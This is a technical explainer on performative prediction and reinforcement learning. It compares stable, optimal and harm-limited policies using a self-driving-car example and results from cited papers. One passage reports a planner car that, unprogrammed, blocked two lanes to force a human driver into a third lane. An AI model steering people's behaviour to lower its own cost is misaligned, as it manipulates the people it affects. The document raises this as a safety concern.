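1. Stay in the environment of the stable model and switch to the optimal model. The loss rises by at least ½m·d², because the stable model is the minimum there. In the speed example it rises by 0.02.
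2. Keep the optimal model and let the environment adapt to it. The environment moves by at most ε·d, so the loss falls by at most L_z·ε·d. In the example it falls by 0.03.
3. The optimal model has the lower performative risk (or an equal one), so the fall is at least as large as the rise. Hence ½m·d² ≤ L_z·ε·d, and dividing by ½m·d gives the bound.

For speeds between 0 and 1, L_z and m are both 1, so the bound is 0.5. The true distance is 0.2.

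A bound of 0.5 on a range of length 1 is not very informative, and this is a common problem. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that L_z is often so large that the bound excludes nothing, and that a stable point can even have the highest performative risk. Their counterexample is easy to adapt to our street. Suppose that pedestrians ignore a stationary car and otherwise give way by 0.6v. A parked car then records z = 0, and its data don't show that people would give way if it moved. With z = 0, the speed with the lowest risk is 0, so parking is stable. But the performative risk is ½v² − 0.6v² = −0.1v², which is highest when the car is parked.

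### Why neither is a safety notion

Showing that a car drives at the stable speed, or at the optimal one, is not enough to show that it is safe, because the definitions of stability and optimality don't relate either property to the probability of harm.

Both definitions rank policies by expected loss. In the speed example, the loss depends on the pedestrians only through average z, so two streets with the same average have the same stable speed and the same optimal speed. Harm, however, depends on the rare pedestrians who don't notice the car. Suppose Street B has more of these pedestrians than Street A, but everyone else on Street B gives way slightly further, so the averages match. The harm rates below are also constructed, and each is the share of trips at a given speed that end in harm once pedestrians have adapted to that speed.

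| Speed | Cost | Harm on Street A | Harm on Street B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.4 (stable) | −0.08 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 0.6 (optimal) | −0.09 | 0.9% | 7% |

If the tolerated rate is 1%, both speeds are acceptable on Street A and both are unacceptable on Street B. Changing the numbers in the last column wouldn't affect the first two columns. The slowest speed, 0.2, is the only acceptable speed in the table for Street B, but it isn't stable because engineers who follow the data collected at that speed would switch to 0.35.

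Stability requires only that a choice be optimal for the data it produces. Sometimes every choice meets this requirement. If pedestrians always gave way by exactly v, each speed would be optimal for the data collected at that speed, so every speed would be stable. Miller and colleagues construct a prediction problem with this property and compare it to telling a student that they will probably fail, which may discourage them from studying.

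Another problem with optimality is that it can reward the car for steering pedestrians' behavior. The cost is the same whether a pedestrian steps back out of courtesy or jumps back in fright, and the optimal speed rises as people give way more readily. If pedestrians gave way by an extra 0.35 per unit of speed instead of 0.25, the stable speed would rise from 0.40 to 0.46, but the optimal speed would rise from 0.6 to 1, the fastest allowed.

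Real planners do find such strategies. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that plans with a model of how people respond to it. The car blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, although nobody had programmed it to do this. It also backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. The optimisation doesn't distinguish this courtesy from the blocking unless the cost function scores them differently.

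Adding the harm to the cost may not change which models are stable. Miller and colleagues show that a penalty that depends only on the outcome z leaves the set of stable points unchanged, because z stays fixed while we compare models. For example, if we add 0.2z to the car's cost to penalize the trouble that giving way causes, the stable speed is still 0.4, while the optimal speed drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Doubling the penalty lowers the optimal speed to 0.4.

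A penalty for harm can therefore change which policy is optimal, but it doesn't cap that policy's harm rate, because a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh any fixed penalty. Engineers could raise the penalty until the optimal policy harms people in fewer than 1% of trips, but to know when to stop, they would have to measure the harm rate under that policy, which means checking the 1% limit directly.

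### Harm at most α in the environment the policy produces

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate, needs this third condition:

Pr(harm when the car follows π) ≤ α, in the environment that π itself produces

In the notation above, the safety limit requires DPR(π, π) to be at most α, with a loss of 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. A test on logs collected under π_old estimates DPR(π_old, π), which can be below α even when DPR(π, π) is above it.

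*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for policies chosen from data. Each policy depends on a single threshold, such as the score an applicant needs for a loan. The paper requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold has risk at most α on the distribution it induces. The δ allows for the chance that the calibration data were misleading. Every threshold deployed along the way must also meet the limit, since people can be harmed before the process finishes.

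A small ε doesn't guarantee that this condition will still hold under the next policy, because ε-sensitivity limits changes only in the averages of functions that vary gradually with z. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and its probability can jump. If every pedestrian passes 80.5 cm from the car and harm means coming within 80 cm, a shift of 1 cm toward the car raises the harm rate from 0 to 100%, even though W₁ is only 1 cm.

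A safety argument therefore has to assume something about harm itself. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) assumes that, for any fixed decision, the probability of breaking the requirement changes by at most L_P per unit of change in the deployed decision. Li and colleagues assume a similar limit on how fast the distribution of losses can shift. Such an assumption is stronger than a small ε, and averages can't provide the evidence engineers would need for it.

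### The case for each aim

The best argument for stability is that engineers can check it. They collect data under the current policy, refit, and see whether the refitted policy does better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that no such test exists for optimality, because the data generally can't show how other models would perform after deployment. Engineers also have no reason to retrain a stable policy, so the next update won't make a harm rate measured under it out of date. And refitting treats people's behaviour as fixed, so it never selects a policy for its effect on that behaviour, though the policy may still change the behaviour by accident.

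Stable policies are also becoming easier to find. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents algorithms that find approximately stable models or mixtures with exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier method, without assuming that D(·) is continuous. This reduction matters when each deployment exposes people to an untried policy.

Miller and colleagues make the best case for optimality. Performative risk is what the operator actually experiences, and their counterexample shows that retraining can settle on the worst possible model. They also show when the optimum can be found. Let β be the smoothness of the loss, the most that its slope in θ can change per unit of change in z. If ε ≤ m/(2β) and a condition called mixture dominance holds, the performative risk is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill reaches the optimum. Mixture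 dominance requires that, for any two models, no model does worse on average in the environment of the model midway between them than in an even blend of their two environments. The same must hold for uneven blends, with the model between them weighted to match. In the speed example m and β are both 1, so the limit on ε is 0.5. Retraining is sure to settle if ε is below m/β, which is twice that limit.

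Their method for finding the optimum has two stages. The first deploys randomly chosen models and fits a line to the responses. For our car, this would mean trying various speeds and estimating the 0.3 and the 0.25. The second minimises the predicted performative risk on a computer. They tested the method on a simulated bank whose applicants adjust their details to get loans. It needed only a few thousand samples, while a general-purpose search that didn't model the response was still improving after a million. Both were more accurate than retraining when applicants responded weakly. When applicants responded strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, but the general-purpose search failed.

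A bank can try out random lending rules at some expense, but trying out random driving policies near pedestrians could injure someone. An optimal rule can also burden the people it judges. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that if a bank assumes perfectly rational applicants, its optimal rule imposes a higher "social burden", a measure of this effect, than the optimal rules under a broad class of other assumptions about behaviour.

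Still, refusing to plan for one's influence on people has drawbacks. A car that nudges into a lane will influence the drivers there whether or not its planner models the effect. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes planners that use this influence to move human drivers towards safer outcomes. If the cost function measures safety well, optimality, unlike stability, rewards this use of influence.

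The third condition matters because a safety case has to establish it. It doesn't require convexity or a unique solution, and both stable and unstable policies can meet it. But it can't be the only aim, because a policy that keeps a car parked usually meets it. Li and colleagues therefore also ask that the risk not be far below α, so that the policy isn't needlessly cautious.

Performative optimality is hard to verify before deployment. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' version is a planner that minimises cost subject to a limit on the probability of harm, an ideal they call "unfortunately unattainable". There is fairly little research on constraints of this kind. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization*, observe that work on performative prediction often lets decisions affect the data behind the loss but not the data behind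 the constraints. Their method lets decisions affect both when the constraints are linear.

We can also combine the aims by looking for a stable decision that satisfies a safety limit. The "performative solution" of Zhu and Han is a decision that, in the environment it produces, keeps the probability of a violation within the limit and has the lowest loss of all decisions that would do so there. This adds the missing safety condition and keeps most of what makes stability easy to check. But as with stability, the comparison excludes any policy with lower loss that would be safe in the environment that policy produces but not in the current one.

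## When repeated re-estimation settles, oscillates or has no resting point

The usual way to look for a stable model is to keep refitting and redeploying. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation and treat it as a map G from the deployed model to the next one:

G(θ) = the model θ′ that minimises DPR(θ, θ′)

A model is stable if G maps it to itself. Repeated refitting may converge to a stable model, oscillate around one indefinitely, or never settle because no stable model exists.

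### Three loops with the same stable point

Suppose a car's monitor outputs a single number θ, its estimate of the share of crossings at one dangerous junction that end in a near miss. The car slows in proportion to θ, so a higher estimate leads to fewer near misses. The engineers refit the monitor by setting θ to the share they observed in the latest week, which minimises squared error.

Suppose the share of near misses is 0.6 − 0.5θ. If the first monitor outputs 0.5, the week's data contain 35% near misses, so the next monitor outputs 0.35. The car then slows less and the share rises to 42.5%. The table continues this loop and adds two others in which near misses respond more strongly to the estimate. (A share can't fall below zero, so the last formula stops there.)

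| Refit | Share is 0.6 − 0.5θ | Share is 0.8 − θ | Share is 1 − 1.5θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.300 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.406 | 0.500 | 0.906 |
| 5 | 0.397 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.402 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

In every column, 0.4 is a stable estimate, because near misses occur 40% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.4. Refitting converges to 0.4 only when the response is weak. With a slope of 1, the estimate alternates between 0.5 and 0.3. With a slope of 1.5, the swings grow until the estimate alternates between 0 and 1.

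### The contraction theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of refitting multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ:

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ · ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = εβ/m

Let d be the distance between θ and θ′, and D the distance between their refits. If the best models lie inside the allowed range and not at its edge, the proof goes like this:

1. On the data that θ′ produces, G(θ′) is the best model, so the slope of the average loss is zero there.
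2. Replace those data with the data that θ produces. The records move by at most εd on average, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. The slope at G(θ′) is now at most εβd.
3. On these new data the best model is G(θ). Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least m for each unit of distance from the best model, so the slope at G(θ′) is at least mD.
4. Hence mD ≤ εβd, and dividing by m gives D ≤ ρd.

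If ρ is below 1, there is at most one stable model, because refitting brings any two different models closer together but leaves stable models unchanged. After t refits, the distance to the stable model is at most ρ^t times the starting distance. By this bound, 7 refits are enough to reduce the distance to 1% of its starting value when ρ is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99.

The sensitivity ε is zero for a monitor that only writes to a log, and large for one that controls the brakes on a street where people watch the cars closely. The smoothness β measures how much a changed record can alter the gradient of the loss. The convexity constant m measures how sharply the loss rises as the fit moves away from its best value. It is small if, say, two of the monitor's inputs nearly always rise and fall together, because different weightings of them then fit the data almost equally well.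 In the junction example, squared error makes β and m both 2, so they cancel and ρ equals the slope of the response, which is 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

Engineers can get a lower bound on ρ from their own refits. In the first column of the table, each change is half the size of the one before, so ρ is at least 0.5. It could be higher, because ρ covers the worst pair of models and the refits may never have come near that pair.

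The theorem also assumes that each refit uses the whole distribution D(θ). With a finite sample per round, Perdomo and colleagues need ρ below ½ and prove only that the refits end up near the stable model. The amount of data their proof requires grows very fast with the number of measurements in each record. With ten measurements per record, halving the allowed distance from the stable model multiplies the required data by about 2^10, or 1,024.

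### Why each condition matters

Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting can fail if any one of the conditions is dropped. At ρ = 1 it cycles, as the middle column of the table shows. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, give a minimal example of the same cycle, in which the data are always the negative of the model, so refitting turns x into −x and back.

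Without strong convexity, repeated refitting can oscillate even when the outcome responds only slightly to the deployed model. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ, with ε > 0. After the engineers deploy any positive θ, y is positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the next refit gives +1. The refits then alternate between −1 and +1 forever, even if ε is one in a million, because the loss is a straight line in θ and any nonzero slope puts its minimum at an endpoint.

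Smoothness rules out losses whose slope jumps when a record changes slightly. Fitting the monitor to a yes-or-no label for harm creates such a jump because a 1 cm shift can change every label, as with the 80 cm limit.

Regularisation, which adds a penalty on large parameters, can make a loop with ρ above 1 settle, because it raises m and so lowers ρ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can also destroy the equilibria worth finding, and the junction shows how. Adding θ² to the loss in the loop with slope 1.5 lowers ρ to 0.75, so refitting settles. But it settles on an estimate of 29% when 57% of crossings end in a near miss. The penalty halves every estimate, so the engineers would have a stable monitor that understates the risk by half.

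When ρ > 1, a stable model still exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the sensitivity is finite, and the parameters are confined to a closed, bounded range, but refitting may not reach it. If the sensitivity is infinite, there may be no stable model.

### An alarm that never settles

Perdomo and colleagues give a small example of this that can naturally be read as an alarm. A monitor outputs an estimated risk θ between 0 and 1. If θ is ½ or more, the monitor intervenes and no harm occurs. If θ is below ½, it does nothing and harm occurs.

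If the initial monitor outputs 0, it never steps in and harm occurs every time, so the refitted monitor outputs 1. That monitor always steps in, so the new data contain no harm and the next refit gives 0 again. The estimates alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely. No estimate is stable, because any estimate of ½ or more leads to a refit of 0, and any estimate below ½ leads to a refit of 1.

The performatively optimal risk estimate is exactly ½. A monitor that outputs ½ always steps in and prevents all harm, so the observed rate of harm is zero and the estimate is always wrong. Engineers who judged the monitor on its own data would replace it with one that outputs 0, and the harm would return.

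The cause is the threshold. An estimate can move gradually, but the alarm turns it into a yes or a no, so going from 0.4999 to 0.5001 changes the outcome completely. That change is 5,000 times as large as the change in the estimate, and the ratio grows without limit as estimates on opposite sides of the threshold get closer together, so no finite ε bounds it.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo argue that such jumps are common in practice, citing Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System as an example. Since 2012, the system has scored pupils in grades 5 to 8 on how likely they are to finish high school on time and sorted them into risk categories at fixed cut-offs. The state's education department recommends that schools look first at the high-risk group. Farina and Perdomo write that the chance of graduating has a "discontinuous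 jump" at the cut-off.

The evidence that the high-risk label itself changed pupils' outcomes is weak. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk, but this gap mostly shows that the scores were accurate. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) isolates the label's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just on either side of the cut-off. It estimates that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the label may have had no effect. One possible reason given in the paper is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. A car's safety filter that brakes whenever the score passes a threshold depends much less on such follow-up,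 so a jump in outcomes at the threshold should be easier to detect there.

Even a real jump for individuals doesn't always make D(·) jump. If a monitor scores 1,000 crossings and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, raising every score by 0.001 moves about one crossing past the threshold, and the data as a whole hardly change. If the scores are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55 instead, the same increase moves about ten crossings, or 1% of the total. The sensitivity is then finite but around 10, far too high for the contraction theorem to apply. D(·) is truly discontinuous only when many cases have the same score, as when one estimate covers a whole junction.

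### How hard it is to find a single stable model

When refitting overshoots, taking smaller steps can help. In the loop with slope 1.5, moving only halfway to each refit gives estimates of 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, which are settling. Perhaps, then, the trouble lies with refitting, and a better method would always find the stable model.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable model with many parameters is PPAD-hard when ρ is only slightly above 1, even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. An efficient algorithm for this problem is therefore very unlikely to exist.

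PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Imagine a building with too many rooms to list, joined by one-way corridors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. You start in a room with a way out and no way in. If you keep walking, you must reach a dead end, because the number of rooms is finite and returning to an earlier room would require another way into it. The problem is to find a dead end without walking through an astronomical number of rooms. A problem is PPAD-hard if solving it efficiently would let us solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is equally hard, and Anagnostides and colleagues think it is unlikely that an efficient algorithm for it exists.

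Their proof hides a hard puzzle inside the way people respond. Take any function T for which it is hard to find a point x with T(x) = x, and let the data respond to a deployed model x with

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

With a suitable quadratic loss, refitting x gives exactly g(x), so the stable models are the solutions of the puzzle. If λ is small, g(x) stays close to x and the sensitivity is barely above 1. But g must then be solved more precisely, because an error in solving g corresponds to an error 1/λ times as large in solving T. The ρ at which the problem is shown to be hard therefore depends on the accuracy the engineers want. For a tolerance of 0.001, in the paper's measure, the problem is already hard at a ρ of about 1.07.

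A separate result requires no assumption about PPAD. Just above ρ = 1, any method that learns about the world only by deploying a model and seeing its refit can need exponentially many deployments in the number of parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues show that efficient methods exist when ρ ≤ 1, even when plain refitting cycles forever.

These results describe the worst case. A monitor with one parameter and a continuous response is easy to stabilise at any ρ by deploying an estimate, checking whether its refit is higher or lower, and halving the interval accordingly. But the results rule out a general guarantee for monitors with thousands of parameters in environments that react strongly.

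### Mixtures from no-regret algorithms

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

Their result uses the idea of regret from online learning, the study of algorithms that update after every observation. Over T rounds, an algorithm deploys models θ₁, …, θ_T and sees records z₁, …, z_T. Its regret is

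Regret = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ)

Regret is the total loss of the models an algorithm used, minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same records. With a no-regret algorithm, regret per round approaches zero whatever records arrive.

The alarm shows the difference between algorithms. Refitting on the latest record alone gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and a loss of 1 in every round. A constant estimate of ½ would have lost ¼ per round on the same records, so the regret per round stays at ¾ for ever. Now refit on all past records instead, which means setting θ to the average outcome so far. Starting from 0, the estimates are

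0, 1, ½, 1/3, ½, 2/5, ½, 3/7, ½, 4/9, …

The total regret is about 1.9 after ten rounds and still only 3.1 after a thousand, which is 0.003 per round.

Farina and Perdomo prove that drawing with equal probability from the models a no-regret algorithm produces over T rounds gives a mixture that is stable to within regret/T. Standard no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the record that will test it. An environment that reacts to the model is one such opponent, so the guarantee holds however the environment reacts. On the records seen, therefore, no single model beats the deployed ones by more than regret/T per round.

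The last step extends the bound from the observed records to the distributions that generated them. The algorithm fixes θ_t before z_t is drawn from D(θ_t), so in every round the gap between the observed loss and its expected value is zero on average, given everything that happened before. These gaps form a martingale difference sequence, so they cancel in expectation and the bound carries over to the mixture. The argument does not require D(·) to be continuous, let alone ρ to be small. The distance from stability shrinks roughly as (log T)/T for strongly convex losses and as 1/√T for losses that are only convex.

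The same argument works when several operators share a road. Farina and Perdomo note that an earlier theorem for this case needed the sum of the operators' squared ρ values to be below 1, so four fleets with a ρ of 0.5 each would not meet the condition. If the fleets use no-regret algorithms, their joint history is stable however many there are.

### Fewer deployments

The drawback is that every model in the mixture has to be deployed first, and T may be in the thousands. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments to roughly d · log(1/τ), where d is now the number of parameters and τ the permitted distance from stability. They also prove that for small τ no method can do much better in the worst case.

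Their algorithm keeps a region of parameter values still under consideration. In each round it does the following:

1. Deploy a model from near the middle of the region and collect a batch of records.
2. Compute the direction in which the average loss falls on those records, treating the records as fixed.
3. Discard the part of the region that lies in the opposite direction.

When the region is small enough, a computer finds weights for the deployed models such that no single model does noticeably better than the weighted mixture. This last step needs no new data.

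In the alarm example, the algorithm repeatedly halves its search interval. It deploys ½ and no harm occurs, so it tries ¼. Harm occurs there, so it tries 0.375, then 0.4375 and so on. After ten deployments the interval runs from 0.499 to ½, and an equal mixture of those two values is within 0.0005 of stability. Refitting on all past data would take about 7,000 rounds to get that close.

Both methods assume that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is false for neural networks. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss, with values between 0 and 1, for which every mixture is at least ¼ away from stability.

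### What a stable mixture is worth for safety

Under the mixture of ½ and 0.499, the monitor steps in and prevents harm when the operator draws ½, but harm occurs when the operator draws 0.499. The mixture is almost perfectly stable. It is also well calibrated, because it predicts a risk of about 50% and harm follows half the time. Its squared error is almost as low as that of the performatively optimal monitor, which always outputs ½, but it prevents only half the harm, while the optimal monitor prevents all of it.

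Adding harm to the loss wouldn't remove the problem, because stability is a property of the average over draws. Suppose a mixture contains 20 driving policies. Nineteen harm someone in 0.2% of trips and one in 15%, so the average is 0.94%, which meets a limit of 1%. This average is defensible if each car draws a new policy for every trip. A pedestrian about to meet a car then faces a risk of 0.94%, and it makes no difference to them whether the uncertainty comes from the draw or from the traffic. The defence is much weaker if a city's whole fleet draws one policy a month, because the city then spends some months at 15%. It is also awkward for an operator to keep using a policy it knows from its own logs to be dangerous.

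The operator could discard that policy, since it has data on each one. But the stability guarantee covers the full mixture, and what is left may not be stable. The engineers could instead restrict the search to safe models from the start, which works if those models form a convex set. But they would have to know that set before deploying anything, and they don't yet know how people respond to each model.

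The guarantee weakens further when the data depend on the whole history of deployments. Farina and Perdomo can still show that no single model would have done better on the records of those T rounds, but this doesn't mean that drawing from the same models next year will be stable, because by then people will have a different history.

The best answer to these worries is that a single model can sometimes replace the mixture. Farina and Perdomo prove that the average of the models in a mixture is stable, to within the same tolerance, if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and ρ is at most 1. The mixture must also meet a slightly stronger condition than stability, which uses slopes of the loss instead of differences in loss. Their halving algorithm can produce mixtures that meet this condition, given large enough batches of data. The operator can then deploy the averaged model as the monitor,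 so safety doesn't depend on a random draw and engineers can test and certify the monitor like any other.

This helps most when ρ is at or just below 1. Plain refitting then cycles or takes hundreds of rounds, while the new method doesn't slow down. It doesn't help with strong responses or thresholds, which were the reason for using mixtures. For the alarm, the average of ½ and 0.499 is just below ½, so the collapsed monitor would never step in and harm would occur every time.

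## Stable policies when effects unfold over many steps

The monitors in the last section made one prediction at a time. A car makes hundreds of choices on a single trip, and each one affects the situation it faces next. If pedestrians respond to a new policy by stepping out slightly earlier, the car brakes earlier, reaches the next crossing at a different moment and meets different people there.

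A Markov decision process is the standard model for such sequences. It consists of states, actions, the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, a distribution p₀ of starting states and a discount factor γ. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10.

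*Performative Reinforcement Learning*, by Debmalya Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic, lets both the dynamics and the rewards depend on the deployed policy. Write V(π′; π) for the value of policy π′ in the environment that π produces. The earlier definitions of stable and optimal still apply, except that the goal is now to maximize value instead of minimizing risk. Stable and optimal policies can still differ, even in a problem with a single state.

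### Counting visits

With more states, it isn't obvious that a stable policy exists. The usual existence proof requires any blend of two optimal policies to be optimal too, which can fail. Suppose one policy always takes route A and would drive badly on route B, while another always takes B and would drive badly on A. Both can be optimal, because neither ever takes the route it would drive badly. But a policy that blends their choices state by state will sometimes take a route and drive it badly.

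The researchers avoid this problem by describing each policy through its occupancy measure d(s, a), here scaled to count discounted visits, so that all the entries add up to 1/(1 − γ). The value is then Σ d(s, a)·r(s, a), which is linear in d. The visits must also balance, because the car can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere:

Σ_a d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ d(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

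Blending two occupancy measures is equivalent to choosing one of two policies at random at the start and following it throughout, so a blend of best solutions is also a best solution. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a stable occupancy measure exists if the dynamics and rewards have finite sensitivity to d. Dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s converts this occupancy measure back into a policy.

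Retraining may still fail to find a stable policy because the objective is linear, so the best solution can jump, as it did between −1 and +1 in the earlier example. The researchers therefore subtract a regularisation penalty, (λ/2)·Σ d(s, a)², from the objective so that the best solution moves gradually.

There is a further complication that prediction doesn't have. A bank can deploy any model whatever its applicants do, but when the dynamics change, so does the set of visiting patterns that are possible at all. The proof deals with this by switching to the dual problem, which puts a price on each balance equation and has no such moving limits. It shows that retraining converges to a single stable point if

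λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_P) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_P are the sensitivities of the rewards and the dynamics.

This condition is very demanding. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must be about 2 million. If there are four actions, the penalty is then at least 2.5 million, while the total reward is at most 10. The resulting policy would be stable mainly because rewards had almost no effect on it and it visited all states as evenly as it could. For a car, those states include the ones its designers most want it to avoid, such as near misses, because the penalty is the same for every state.

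The difficulty persists in larger models. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the result to huge state spaces in which a limited number of features determine the rewards and dynamics. Its theorem also separately limits how sensitive the dynamics can be, so if people respond too strongly, no amount of regularisation is enough.

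Engineers who have only logs must also assume overlap, which means that the best policy for the new environment doesn't visit any state-action pair much more often than the deployed policy did. If the deployed cars never entered a certain lane, engineers can't tell from the logs whether the best policy would use it.

### A grid world with an override

The experiments in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* suggest that the real threshold can be far lower than the theorem's. A learning agent proposes moves for a figure that must cross a grid to a goal. The penalty for entering a cell is 0.01 for ordinary cells, 0.02 for some others and 0.5 for dangerous ones. A group of followers can override each move by majority vote, and each follower receives a penalty of 0.05 for intervening. Each follower works from a slightly different map, which may show danger where the learner's map shows none.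 The set-up is a little like a self-driving car with a safety driver who adjusts to the car's habits.

The followers intervene more often when they expect to gain more from it, and a sharpness setting controls how strongly the expected gain affects their choice. If one of two options is better by 0.01, a follower picks it 52% of the time at sharpness 10 and 88% of the time at sharpness 200. At sharpness 200, retraining with λ = 1 did not settle. At sharpness 10, it settled once λ was large enough, and larger values made it settle faster. Retraining also settled when each round took a small step towards the new best policy, but it diverged when the steps were large.

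When the learner had to estimate its environment from sampled trips, it ended up near the stable point, and more trips brought it closer. These results are for one small grid. They measure how much the visits change between rounds and don't include how often the figure entered the dangerous cells.

### When the system amplifies early errors

The grid has a finite number of cells, but the systems that control engineers work with usually have continuous positions and speeds. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study the linear case:

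x_{t+1} = (A + Δ_t)·x_t + B·u_t + w_t

Here x is the state, u the control action and w a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, and Δ_t is a random change in A whose distribution depends on the policy. The policy has a fixed part, which pushes the state back towards its target, and an adjustable part M, which reacts to the last few disturbances. Retraining changes only M.

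Each time step has its own sensitivity ε_t, the most that the distribution of Δ_t can move per unit of change in M. A change in the dynamics at step t affects every later state, so the condition for a unique stable controller adds up all these effects:

Σ_t ε_t · (ν_{t+1} + … + ν_T) < m

The weight ν_i grows with how large the state can get at step i, and m is the strong convexity of the total cost over all T steps. Dividing the left side by m gives the counterpart of ρ for a whole run, and retraining converges if this ratio is below 1.

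Suppose first that the system is strongly stable, meaning that the fixed part of the controller shrinks deviations whatever Δ_t is. The weights then stay bounded, and a stable controller exists if the sum of the sensitivities is small enough, regardless of when in the run the environment responds.

Timing matters a great deal if the system amplifies deviations, as when a truck reverses a trailer and the angle between them grows unless the driver corrects it. If deviations grow by at least 10% per step over 60 steps, the condition can hold only if each ε_t is below a constant divided by 1.1^(60−t) − 1. This limit is about 3,000 times as strict on the first step as on the last, so the sensitivities have to be smallest at the start of the run and may grow towards the end.

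Cai and colleagues tested this on a simulated investor who trades ten stocks over 60 days and whose trades influence prices. They arranged one set of sensitivities in ascending, descending or random order. Their method converged for all three orders when the dynamics were strongly stable, but only for the ascending order when they were unstable. They conclude that large early sensitivities rule out a stable controller, but their proof shows only that their sufficient condition fails in that case, so a stable controller might still exist.

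For a monitor on an unstable plant (the system under control), sensitivity averaged over the run is nearly useless. Two trucks can have the same average, but the one whose gravel shifts in the first metre of the manoeuvre is in far more danger. Engineers need to measure how the opening steps respond to a new policy, and pooling errors from the whole run obscures that response. Where possible, a better remedy is to strengthen the fixed part of the controller until the system is strongly stable, and only then start retraining.

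The theory assumes that the response changes A but not B, that it is independent from step to step, and that the algorithm observes the true A + Δ_t at every step. A real monitor would have to estimate that matrix from the motion it is trying to predict.

### Measuring before people have adapted

The results so far assume that the environment has fully responded by the time anyone collects data. Brown and colleagues show that memory can make a loop diverge when it would otherwise settle. In an adaptation of their example, a monitor predicts θ, the number of pedestrians per minute who cross away from the traffic lights. Cars yield more when θ is high, which encourages more people to cross. Without memory, the actual number is 1 + 0.6θ. If engineers start with θ = 1 and set it to the latest count each week, the counts are 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 and 2.31, approaching 2.5.

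If habits carry over, each week's number is 1 + 0.6θ plus 0.6 times the previous week's number. The counts become 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and 7.44, and they keep growing.

We can see the cause by holding θ fixed until people finish adapting. The count then settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so raising θ by 1 eventually adds 1.5 pedestrians per minute. An engineer who counts again only a week after raising θ by 1 finds an increase of 0.6 and expects the loop to converge. In general, if ε bounds the response both to the model and to the previous distribution, Brown and colleagues prove that refitting converges when ε(1 + β/m) < 1. For squared error, this means ε below ½ instead of below 1. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε).

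Memory can also stabilize refitting. At the junction from the last section, the share of near misses was 1 − 1.5θ and refitting swung between 0 and 1. If only a fifth of the response arrives each week, the weekly estimates go from 0.5 to 0.45, 0.425 and 0.413, then settle at 0.4, because slow adaptation has the same effect as taking small steps. If engineers waited for full adaptation before every refit, the swings would return.

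The best time to refit depends on the loop, but a safety limit has to hold once people have adapted. Suppose the limit is near misses on 1.5% of trips, and a new policy will eventually raise the rate from 0.5% to 3%. Each week, the rate rises by a fifth of the remaining gap. After the first three weeks, the rates are 1.0%, 1.4% and 1.7%, so the policy passes its first two weekly checks even though the rate will eventually reach twice the limit.

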